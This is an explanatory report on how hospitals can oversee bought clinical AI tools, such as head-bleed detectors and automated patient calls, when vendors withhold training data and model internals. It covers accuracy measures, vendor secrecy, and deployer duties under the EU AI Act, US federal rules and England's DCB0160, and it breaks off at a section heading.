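# Hospital oversight of vendor AI without access to training data or model internals

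## What a hospital can and cannot see of an AI tool it has bought

Hospitals buy artificial intelligence (AI) software for clinical jobs such as reading scans, predicting which patients will deteriorate, and telephoning people after they go home. The company that makes or supplies the software is the vendor, and the hospital that uses it in care is the deploying hospital. Law and professional bodies expect the deploying hospital to oversee what it has bought, through duties such as testing the tool on local patients, watching whether it stays accurate, and noticing when the vendor has altered it. Each duty requires evidence from the hospital's own records or from the vendor's files, which the hospital usually cannot open. For each duty, the question is therefore whether the hospital holds the evidence it needs.

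Two kinds of tool show how differently this can turn out. The first examines each head scan as it arrives and raises an alert when it suspects bleeding inside the skull (intracranial hemorrhage), so that someone opens that scan sooner. Such bleeding affects roughly 25 people in every 100,000 each year, according to the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, and patients do better when treatment starts within hours. Doctors look for it with computed tomography (CT), and how well they read the scan varies with experience, workload and fatigue.

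The second kind is an automated telephone call, in which speech software rings patients after treatment, asks set questions, and passes worrying answers to staff. A second radiologist can reread an archived scan a year later, but a call leaves only what the patient said, or the software's interpretation of it.

### One case, from the scanner to the clinician

Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)* is a model card, a short standard-form description of an AI tool, for a product that detects bleeding inside the skull and is sold in the US, the EU, the UK and several other markets. The health-data standards body HL7 publishes a fuller version of the card, which describes how a scan is processed. The software fetches the scan from the hospital's imaging system, removes information that identifies the patient, and uploads the images to the cloud, where the vendor's model analyses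 them. If the model flags a possible bleed, a notification appears in an application on the clinician's desktop. In the vendor's test at five US centres, this process took 33.5 seconds on average, counting only the bleeds the tool caught.

The clinician gets very little from the model itself. It sends either nothing or a notification with a compressed preview image, which carries a warning against diagnostic use. The clinician then has to open the full scan and read it in the ordinary way.

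Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke runs on a server either in the cloud or on the hospital's own premises, according to a summary published by the US device regulator, the FDA (2025). Running it on the premises changes where the patient data are stored but does not by itself let the hospital look inside the model. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of qER, a product for detecting head bleeds, at the University Hospital of Poitiers in France. Radiologists there received a copy of the scan with the suspect area marked, and a one-line report when the tool found nothing.

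In *LOLATAO* (Santamaría, Antón-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), a Spanish hospital used a commercial voice assistant to telephone 50 patients on blood thinners. The hospital's blood specialists wrote the questions and decided which answers should trigger an alert, such as a missed dose or a bleed. The hospital therefore knew the alert rules exactly, unlike the radiologists in Poitiers, but it could not inspect how the vendor's software turned patients' spoken replies into coded answers. When an answer met the definition of an alert, the responsible doctor received a notification, checked the patient's history and decided whether to act. The 579 calls produced 296 alerts, and the doctors intervened 55 times.

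### What the hospital can work out from its own records

After a few months of use, a hospital has the tool's inputs and outputs, some logs, the patients' later diagnoses and outcomes, their age, sex and other demographic details, and the reactions of its staff. It can measure a good deal about the tool with these data. Mabit and colleagues took 682 consecutive scans of adults with head injuries. Two radiologists read every scan without seeing the tool's answer, and the tool was scored against the verdict they agreed on, known as the reference standard. The counts were as follows.

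| | Bleed present | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged the scan | 87 | 46 | 133 |
| Tool did not flag it | 11 | 538 | 549 |
| Total | 98 | 584 | 682 |

Three measures come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Here it is 87 of 98, or 88.8%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged: 538 of 584, or 92.1%.
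- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 87 of 133, or 65.4%. About one flag in three was a false alarm.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is, and this matters when a hospital compares its own results with the vendor's. The FDA (2025) also published a summary of Scaida BrainCT-ICH, another head-bleed tool, with a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 88.7% on 294 test scans. Bleeds made up 63.9% of that test set, so about 93% of the tool's flags would have been correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity in Poitiers, where 14.4% of scans showed a bleed, the figure would drop to about 56%. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, studied 2,960 scans at a German hospital, 10.5% of them with bleeds, and at that rate fewer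 than half of the flags would be right. (These are calculations. In practice sensitivity and specificity can shift between hospitals too.)

Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in a network that reads scans remotely, all of whom had access to an FDA-cleared AI tool for detecting head bleeds. Only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only 21 agreed that the tool correctly identified most bleeds. A survey of opinions can't establish whether the radiologists were right about how many bleeds it identified.

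Two further measures require a model's scores as well as its alerts. Many models compute a score, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but also produces more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this trade-off over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures how closely the predicted risks match how often patients have the condition. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it puts at 20% risk have the condition.

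A hospital that receives only flags cannot check calibration, and the AUC it calculates is just the average of sensitivity and specificity. Mabit and colleagues report an AUC of 0.9, which is the rounded average of 88.8% and 92.1%, so it probably adds nothing to those two figures. Some products do provide a score, and Tombach and colleagues examined whether one such score could serve as a threshold in clinical use.

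The hospital's records also reveal false alarms more readily than missed bleeds, because a radiologist who opens a flagged scan can see that there is no blood, while a missed bleed produces no alert to question. The Poitiers team knew about the tool's 11 misses because two doctors had reviewed all 682 scans. It also identified a likely cause for most of the 46 false alarms, including 16 calcifications, 9 scanner artefacts and 7 tumours. It did all this without access to the model. But it could only list standard remedies, such as more varied training data or a different threshold, because, as it acknowledged, it lacked the tool's full technical specifications and training details.

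A further 67 adult scans, about 9% of those otherwise eligible, had no result from the tool in the hospital's archive. A hospital can count such gaps, but it may well need the vendor's logs to find out why they happened.

The hospital is in a weaker position with the telephone call. Santamaría and colleagues relied on patients' own reports of missed doses, without pill counts or electronic monitoring to check them. They could check other answers, such as those about hospital admissions, against the medical record.

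### What stays with the vendor

The vendor keeps most of what explains the tool's behaviour. The head-bleed products above show how much of it reaches the public:

- Training data. The card at HL7 gives a floor of 10,000 scans for training, tuning and validation, dates them to 2015–2022, and lists broad world regions. It describes the exact size of the training sets as proprietary.
- Annotation guidelines, the rules that the vendor gave to the people who labelled its data. The FDA summary of Scaida BrainCT-ICH records that three certified neuroradiologists labelled the images and that the most experienced one broke ties. It does not give the rules they followed for doubtful findings.
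- Model internals, meaning the weights, architecture, internal thresholds and code. Aidoc's card covers the architecture in six words: "Custom-built 3D deep convolutional neural network".
- Update history. Aidoc retrains its algorithm periodically, and a company team monitors its performance around the clock. The card mentions reports on this surveillance but makes no promise to send them to hospitals. Tombach and colleagues could run an old and a new version of one tool on the same scans. A hospital that receives only the current version has no way to repeat that comparison.
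- Hosting and subcontractors. Aidoc's card lists a string of security certifications and mentions the cloud without naming the company that runs it.

The vendor also lacks some information. According to Aidoc's card, race, ethnicity, language and social circumstances do not come with the image file, so the company has no access to them. Race data were also unavailable for its 220-scan test. The card nonetheless lists "None" under known biases, which can hardly mean more than that nobody found any. The deploying hospital often has these demographic and social details in its patient records, so it may be better placed than the vendor to judge whether the tool works equally well for different groups of local patients.

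At best, a hospital has black-box access to the tool, meaning it can only supply inputs and see outputs. The review *Ethics of AI in Radiology* distinguishes two problems that the phrase "black box" can refer to. One is lack of disclosure, where the vendor could explain something but does not. The other is the opacity of the model itself, which remains even for people who have its files. Giving the hospital the weights would fix the first problem but leave the second mostly unsolved, because no radiologist can work out how the model detects a bleed by reading millions of numbers. Most hospitals would probably find a dated list of model versions, or the labelling rules, more useful than the model.

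Even black-box access is useful only if the hospital saves the tool's outputs. *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs* describes a model built with a proprietary Google cloud service. The model misclassified eight cases, but the researchers had not saved the individual outputs and could not recover them. They also had no access to the model's internal information, so they could not examine the errors afterwards or rule out that the model had relied on quirks of the dataset instead of signs of disease.

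### Why vendors keep it back

One reason hospitals cannot see a vendor's training data or model internals is commercial protection. *Artificial intelligence, intellectual property, and human rights*, a study of European health systems, explains that AI technologies and their training data can qualify as trade secrets. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret. This protection suits details that a patent does not cover and that rivals would struggle to reverse-engineer. But the owner cannot stop a competitor who works out the same thing independently, so a vendor that relies on trade secrecy has good reason to be nervous about any disclosure. Still, this is a much stronger argument against publication than against showing a document to one customer under a confidentiality agreement.

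The privacy of other hospitals' patients is another reason, and a serious one with head scans. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* points out that a brain scan can encode the shape of the face, so removing the name does not make it anonymous. A vendor that collected scans from dozens of hospitals usually cannot share them with the next customer, even if it is willing. In cancer pathology, *AI-driven pathology in esophageal cancer* reports that intellectual property restrictions and patient privacy clauses together make systematic, large-scale outside validation unfeasible.

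Neither reason does much to justify withholding summary facts, such as how many patients the training data covered, their ages and sexes, and what the labellers counted as positive. Hospitals ask for similar information. For *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 people working in and around hospitals in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. They listed users' questions to vendors, including what data went into the tool, how the company validated it, and what its limitations are. A vendor could answer all of these without releasing any scans.

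*A trustworthy AI reality-check* found that most of the medium-to-high-risk radiology AI products it examined, all with European certification, had no public information on how the vendor collected the training data or whom the data covered. Under purchasing frameworks in the English health service, buyers ask for evidence of safety and effectiveness but do not require full disclosure of datasets, training procedures or architecture, according to Dambha-Miller, Smith and Michels (2026) in *When Innovation Leaves People Behind*. Hospitals therefore depend largely on evidence that the manufacturers produced themselves.

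Some users of these tools do not think checking them is their job. One radiologist told Goerss and colleagues that questioning the validity of certified products was "for other people to do", and assumed that someone responsible had checked every icon on the desktop. Goerss and colleagues call this a dangerous gap in responsibility and believe that most physicians see themselves simply as users. Their formal analysis rests on 16 interviews and group discussions run by the German partner, so it is better evidence that this attitude exists than of how common it is.

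## What the law requires of the hospital

EU law requires a hospital to do some of the checking itself. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, gives some duties to the vendor (the "provider") and others to the hospital (the "deployer"). The hospital holds its duties as an organisation. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, official guidance distinguishes the deployer from the "user" in EU medical device law, who is the health professional or lay person handling the device.

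Most of the hospital's duties under the Act cover only what the hospital controls, although several depend on documents the vendor writes. Under a few American and English rules, the hospital is also expected to find out things that only the vendor knows.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the text of the articles.

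### Which hospital tools the AI Act covers

The main duties attach only to "high-risk AI systems", and a hospital tool can enter that category by two routes.

The first route, Article 6(1), depends on product law. An AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent check before sale. Organisations authorised by governments, called notified bodies, carry out these checks. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, concludes in *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) that most AI devices needing a notified body are high-risk.

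The second route, Article 6(2), covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Few hospital tasks are on the list, but it does include triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services.

Most AI tools in the lowest risk class under EU device law are not high-risk by the Act's first route, because their makers can certify them without a notified body. Unless such a tool appears in Annex III, the Act does not require the vendor to give the hospital detailed instructions or the hospital to monitor the tool. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment should usually be in a higher class. But the class depends on the intended purpose, which the vendor states, so a company that describes its telephone software as a reminder service may well avoid the high-risk rules, leaving the hospital with less information about a tool that has had less outside review.

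Two duties apply whatever the risk class. Under Article 4, the hospital must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though since the 2026 amendment it no longer has to guarantee any particular level. Article 50, which according to COBALT has applied since 2 August 2026, requires vendors, among other things, to design systems that talk to people, such as those making automated calls, so that those people know they are dealing with AI.

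A tool can also fall under both routes. Head-bleed software changes the order in which radiologists open scans, and whether that counts as triage of emergency patients is debatable. The answer affects the start date and determines whether the hospital must tell patients about the tool.

### When the duties begin

As of late 2026, no EU hospital has to comply with Article 26, the main list of deployer duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices. The recitals (the explanatory text at the front of a regulation) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

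If a tool was on the market before the start date, the Act applies only once its design changes significantly. This test applies to the type and model, not to each copy. If a vendor first sold a head-bleed tool in 2026 and has not changed its design since, a private clinic could buy that model in 2030 and neither of them would have the Act's high-risk duties.

Only the vendor knows whether the design has changed. The amended text gives no test for whether periodic retraining like Aidoc's is a significant change of design or ordinary maintenance. A hospital may therefore be unable to tell from its own records whether the Act binds it, and the practical answer is to ask the vendor in writing.

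Vendors and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A public hospital may not be a public authority in this sense, because Article 27 uses a different phrase, "bodies governed by public law". Public hospitals would still be prudent to plan for the 2030 deadline.

The 2026 regulation also provides for some relief where the AI Act and device law overlap. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify which requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 it will limit because product law already gives equal or better protection. That range includes Article 13, which obliges the vendor to inform the hospital, but not Articles 26 and 27, which bind the hospital. The vendor's duties could therefore shrink while the hospital's stay the same. If the Commission applies the equivalence condition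 strictly, the hospital should lose little, because device law already requires instructions for use and any requirement without a counterpart there should remain. If the Commission applies it loosely, the hospital could lose information that device law does not require the vendor to provide.

### What the vendor must supply

Article 13 requires the vendor to provide instructions for use that cover the tool's intended purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, known circumstances that affect that accuracy, foreseeable risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and the maintenance it needs. A separate file, the technical documentation, goes to regulators and notified bodies. Much of what a hospital cannot see is in that file but not in the instructions.

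| Subject | In the instructions the hospital receives | In the file for regulators and notified bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Declared level and the metrics behind it | Test methods and signed test reports |
| Training data | Input specifications or other relevant information on the data sets, "when appropriate" | Origin, selection and main characteristics of the data |
| Annotation guidelines | Nothing specific | Description of the labelling procedures |
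| Patient groups | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Accuracy for the groups the tool is meant for |
| Changes planned before sale | The changes and their effect on performance | A detailed description of the same changes |

In Osborne Clarke's text, the training-data entry reads as a choice between specifications for the input data and other relevant information about the data sets. A vendor could probably satisfy it by stating which scan formats the tool accepts, without disclosing whose scans were used to train it.

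Article 10 of the Act requires vendors to govern how they collect, annotate, label and clean their data, and to examine the data for bias. But the evidence goes into the technical documentation, which neither Article 13 nor Article 26 gives the hospital a right to read. A national authority can demand the documentation on a reasoned request and must then keep it confidential. Under the 2026 changes, small and mid-sized vendors may file a simplified version, so even the regulator will have less detail on some products.

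A hospital therefore has to trust that a notified body read the file properly. The notified body's review has some value because it can see far more than any buyer, but it assesses the product in general, not its use in one hospital's emergency department.

### What the hospital itself must do

Article 26 first requires the hospital to use the tool according to the vendor's instructions. The hospital can check whether staff do this from its own records, without the vendor's help. For example, it can look in its imaging system to see whether radiologists opened the full scan after an alert, which would show whether they heed Aidoc's warning about the preview image. But a tool can work badly on the hospital's patients even when staff follow the instructions perfectly.

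The hospital must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The hospital knows who they are and what training they have had, and only it can give them authority to switch the tool off. The text sets no qualification or minimum number of hours, but it would be hard to argue that staff have the "necessary support" if oversight is added to a full rota.

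Article 14 obliges the vendor to supply a tool whose limits overseers can understand and whose output they can override. The vendor must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it conflicts with the evidence or one's own judgement. These provisions suit a tool that gives an answer for every case. With head-bleed software like Aidoc's, a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm but has no output to override when the tool misses a bleed.

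The hospital must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose, but only to the extent that it controls those data. It usually chooses which scans to send and which scanner and settings to use, and it can compare these choices with the vendor's specifications, if the vendor has given any. The data are judged against the intended purpose, so a hospital can comply without knowing what data the model was trained on. But it could send the right kind of scan from patients quite unlike those in the training set, and complying with this duty would not reveal the mismatch. With an automated call, the hospital may control the questions, as the Spanish team did, but it does not control how patients speak.

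Monitoring is probably the loosest of the hospital's duties. The hospital must monitor the tool's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, pass information to the vendor for its surveillance after sale. Article 26 sets no accuracy measure, sample size or frequency. The hospital has the outputs and the later diagnoses, so it could measure sensitivity and specificity and compare them with the figures the vendor declared. Whether it must do so seems to depend on the vendor's instructions, so the vendor has a large say in how closely its customers check its product.

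The 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to adopt a binding template for vendors' post-sale monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

#### Suspending the tool and reporting harm

Article 26 imposes stronger duties when something goes wrong. If a hospital has reason to consider that the tool, when used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products on sale). The hospital need not prove that the model is at fault, so a run of missed bleeds with no obvious explanation could be enough.

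The hospital can suspend use of the software even when the vendor hosts it, because the hospital can stop sending scans. Finding the cause is harder. The hospital can reconstruct when the scan arrived, whether an alert appeared and when a doctor opened the images, but only the vendor can investigate why the model raised no alert. Article 20 requires a vendor that becomes aware of such a risk to investigate immediately, with the hospital that reported it, and to inform the authorities. The article does not expressly entitle the hospital to a copy of the findings.

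When the tool directly or indirectly leads to a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, the hospital must immediately inform the vendor first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the vendor, the vendor's reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the hospital, with the necessary adaptations.

Under the 2024 wording of Article 73 of the AI Act, vendors of medical devices must report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because device law already requires them to report deaths and serious injuries. Article 26 has no matching exception for hospitals. Read literally, the Act requires the hospital to report a death that the vendor reports separately under device law. National rules may add another reporting route, so a hospital should decide in advance whom to notify and in what order.

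#### Keeping the logs

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. The hospital must keep these logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control", unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The vendor has the same duty for logs under its control.

The hospital may hold the logs if the product runs on its own server, but the vendor probably holds them if it runs in the vendor's cloud. The articles on logs let an authority demand the vendor's copy but give the hospital no such right. However, the instructions must describe, where relevant, how the hospital can collect and store logs itself.

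The Act also has few specific requirements for what medical tools must log. Its detailed list of log entries covers only remote biometric identification. Other systems must log events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring. This could reasonably be read to include the model version, but the text does not mention it.

The legal minimum of six months is short, because a hospital needs well over a year of records to compare one winter with the next, and a patient may complain much later than that. The hospital can keep records for longer by saving the system's outputs in its own archive from the first day, subject to data protection law.

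The remaining duties in Article 26 are less difficult, except for the data protection impact assessment. Before using a high-risk tool at work, the hospital must tell the affected staff and their representatives, and it needs nothing from the vendor to do so. It must also cooperate with the authorities. The impact assessment is a study of privacy risks that EU data law requires before risky processing. The hospital must use the vendor's instructions to complete it, but Article 13 does not require those instructions to include hosting locations or subcontractors, so the hospital has to get these details another way, normally through the contract.

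### Duties that stop at Annex III

Some of the Act's best-known protections do not apply to an ordinary diagnostic device. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the law, omits this limit, but the page says its summaries are not binding. A patient whose scan goes through head-bleed software therefore has no right to notice under Article 26(11) unless the software also counts as emergency triage. Other law may still require notice.

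Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers include public hospitals, since the article covers bodies governed by public law and private organisations that provide public services. However, public hospitals do not have to assess every high-risk tool, because the text in the European Commission's *Article 27* limits the duty to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), which means Annex III. The duty would cover a tool that ranks patients in the emergency department, but it does not cover a head-bleed tool that is high-risk only as a medical device, whether the hospital is public or private.

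Where the assessment applies, the hospital can write most of it alone. It has to describe its own process, how often and for how long it will use the tool, which groups of people the tool will affect, how staff will oversee it, and what will happen if harm occurs. It must also identify the specific risks to those groups, taking the vendor's instructions into account. In similar cases, it may rely on an assessment the vendor has already done, which is convenient but lets the vendor's view of the risks replace the hospital's. The hospital then sends the result to the market surveillance authority.

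National law could extend these requirements. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that member states may demand more rigorous scrutiny before deployment. If that is right, a public hospital in one country could have to do an assessment for its head-bleed tool when a hospital across the border does not.

Article 26(8) has a similar problem. It bars public authorities from using a high-risk system if they find that the vendor has not registered it in the EU's database, but the registration duty applies to Annex III systems. Read on its own, the provision would stop a public hospital from using a lawful medical device that nobody had to register. The drafting is poor, though presumably no regulator will read it that way.

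### When the hospital becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a hospital is no longer treated as a deployer and takes on the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

Ordinary configuration should not count as a substantial modification. If the vendor lets customers choose an alert threshold within a range it tested, the hospital is using the product as designed. Retraining the model on local scans is much more likely to count as one, and setting a threshold that the instructions don't allow for falls somewhere in between.

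Changing a system's purpose is the easiest of these to do by accident. A hospital that repeated the Spanish telephone project under the new rules would be turning a commercial voice assistant into a tool that finds missed doses and bleeds. If that tool counted as a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, the hospital would probably be its provider. It would then have to produce the technical documentation, run a quality management system and obtain the conformity assessment, even though it had not built the speech software.

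A hospital has the strongest claim to the vendor's information when it becomes the new provider, because the original vendor must then cooperate closely with it. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment, this cooperation includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation. Breaches of this duty are subject to fines. Of this information and access, an ordinary deployer is entitled only to the known limitations in its instructions.

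The provision does not override trade secrets, and it does not apply when the original vendor has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells general-purpose software can easily add that restriction to its terms, so a hospital considering repurposing such software should check for it first.

### The United States

Several US federal laws and regulations set the hospital's duties. Any of them may have changed since the dates given here, so a hospital should check the version in force.

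The broadest requirement is a civil rights rule, section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Department of Health and Human Services issued in May 2024. It binds organisations whose health programmes receive federal money, which includes nearly every American hospital. It covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, even if the tool is in a low device class.

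The rule prohibits the hospital from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools. The hospital must also make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. The last two requirements took effect on 1 May 2025.

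Here the law does require information that the hospital doesn't control. To identify the tools, the hospital needs a list of each model's inputs, and for a bought model only the vendor can supply that with certainty. Aidoc's card helps with race and ethnicity, but the hospital has to ask about age and sex. The rule does not ban such inputs, and a model that predicts deterioration may have good reason to use age. Mitigation depends on whether the tool errs more often in some groups, which the hospital has to measure. The AI Act imposes no equivalent duty on deployers, although its new Article 4a permits them to process ethnicity data when they look for bias.

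"Reasonable efforts" softens the demand. In the commentary published with the rule, the department's Office for Civil Rights listed factors that it may weigh:

- the organisation's size and resources
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended and regulators approved, or adapted it
- whether the developer gave it information about the potential for discrimination
- whether it has a process for evaluating its tools, which can include asking the developer, reading the literature and analysing complaints

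A large teaching hospital would have to do more than a rural clinic. Under the third factor, a hospital whose vendor told it nothing may be treated somewhat more leniently. But under the fourth, asking the vendor for information is part of a proper process, so a hospital that never asked is in a weaker position than one whose vendor refused to answer.

Under part 803 of title 21, a hospital that learns a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. The hospital has to report only what it reasonably knows, and it need not investigate by obtaining information to which it has no reasonable access.

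A hospital has no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, although it may do so voluntarily. If an American hospital found 11 missed bleeds, as the Poitiers team did, and no patient was harmed, part 803 would not require it to report any of them. When a tool fails to flag a scan and the patient dies, the hospital can easily overlook the link, because the record shows only that the scan waited in the normal queue. The reporting duty also covers only devices, so it excludes software that doesn't meet the legal definition of one.

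Most of the FDA's other device requirements apply to manufacturers, which must obtain clearance or approval where needed, run a quality system and handle complaints. The agency does not generally supervise how a hospital chooses a cleared tool, tests it locally or trains its staff.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group, published professional guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The guidance goes further than the federal rules on local checking. Under its provisions on bias, hospitals should find out whether developers built and tested a tool on data that represent the hospital's patients,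 but much of that information belongs to the vendor.

The guidance from the Joint Commission and its partner was voluntary when it appeared, and the two bodies planned to follow it with practical playbooks and a voluntary certification. A hospital could ignore it without breaking a federal rule. But Joint Commission accreditation is one way hospitals qualify for Medicare payments, so its recommendations carry more weight than most voluntary documents.

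### England

England's clinical safety standard for organisations that deploy health software, DCB0160, applies to health IT systems in general and is mandatory for the National Health Service under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. The rest of the UK has its own arrangements.

The hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. It must plan how it will manage clinical risk, keep a hazard log, and write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use in that hospital. The hospital builds its safety case on the one the manufacturer produces for the product.

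For a head-bleed tool, one hazard would be that the software misses a bleed and the scan waits in the queue. The hospital has to rate how severe and how likely the harm is, then describe its controls, such as a maximum waiting time for every scan, flagged or not. The hospital knows its own queue, but to rate the likelihood it also needs the tool's miss rate and the share of scans that show a bleed. In Poitiers the tool missed a bleed in about 1.6% of all scans. An English hospital could use that figure or the vendor's, but neither would come from its own patients. DCB0160 requires a judgement about likelihood but does not prescribe a test of the model's accuracy.

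The standard also requires the hospital to repeat its risk process when the system is modified, which Article 26 does not state as explicitly. This is reasonable for a records system that the hospital's own IT department upgrades on a known date. But when a vendor updates a model in its own cloud, the hospital can meet the requirement only if the vendor announces the change or the hospital detects it.

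## Vendor documents and contract terms

A hospital can learn part of what the vendor knows from the documents that come with a tool. Reading them takes little effort, but the vendor decides most of what they contain. The hospital can obtain more by negotiating the contract, ideally before signing, including things that no public document offers, such as notice before the model changes.

Hospitals acquire some AI tools without any negotiation. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector, describes organisations that took an inventory and found AI they had never assessed. It had arrived through a device's firmware update or a newly activated feature of the record system. For such tools, the next real chance to bargain is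 probably when the contract comes up for renewal.

### What a hospital can read

Most medical AI devices come with instructions for use, which set out the tool's purpose, inputs and limits. Article 13 of the AI Act will set their minimum contents in the EU. In the US, the FDA publishes summaries of many of the devices it clears, which vendors normally write. Some vendors also publish a model card, which no regulator has to check.

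The FDA summaries are often the most useful because they contain numbers a hospital can work with. The one for Scaida BrainCT-ICH implies that the test set held about 188 scans with bleeds, of which the tool caught about 163. With a sample of that size, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 91%, even for patients like those in the test. If a rival product advertises a sensitivity three percentage points higher, the difference may be due to chance.

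The documents give much less detail on who the training patients were, how the labellers decided doubtful cases, and how the tool performs in different groups. Aidoc's card and the Scaida summary both have these gaps. When a test result is missing, the vendor may have kept it private or may never have run the test. A hospital should therefore ask both whether the vendor tested the tool by age group, for example, and whether the hospital may see the result.

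### Source attributes in American record software

For certified electronic record systems, American rules went further than a voluntary card. A federal rule known as HTI-1 required their makers to show users a set of facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied, such as a sepsis alert. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued the rule.

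Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 attributes, which covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, known risks, training data, performance, and how the developer would maintain it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, also lists the uses the developer considered out of scope and whether the tool used data on patients' demographics or social circumstances. The descriptions had to be in plain language and accessible from the record system.

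According to ONC, the duty applied only to predictive tools supplied as part of a certified product, whether the health record vendor or someone else had developed them. A deterioration score built into the health record system therefore came with source attributes, but software for detecting head bleeds that a radiology department bought directly from its maker generally did not.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and ends the requirement on 28 December, just under two years after it began. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes the source attributes, users' ability to access and modify them, and the developer's duty to manage the risks of its predictive tools. After public comment, ONC dropped its plan to abolish 20 of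 the 34 certification criteria it had proposed removing in December 2025, but it went ahead with the AI changes.

When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory stance on AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. For the final rule, it also relied on developers' reports of low engagement among most clinical users. Low engagement is a fair reason to remove the attributes from clinicians' screens, but a much weaker reason to stop producing them, because their most likely reader is the committee that decides whether to turn on the tool. That committee may need them only once a year.

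Hospitals and clinicians objected that the HTI-5 change moves the work of vetting AI onto them, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. ONC has left open a return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether that would bring new disclosure duties.

Developers may continue to display the attributes. Commenters on the proposal warned that removed functions could come back as paid extras. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) quotes ONC's answer that customers probably pay for these functions already and that a separate charge would at least let them see the price. That won't reassure a hospital that was previously entitled to the information. It would be sensible for hospitals to save a copy of the attributes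 for every tool in use and to ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to keep them up to date.

Under the federal civil rights rule, the Department of Health and Human Services still requires hospitals to try to find out which of their tools use characteristics such as race and age as inputs. Hospitals could get much of that information directly from the source attributes, but the department no longer requires developers to provide them.

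### What vendors disclose when disclosure is voluntary

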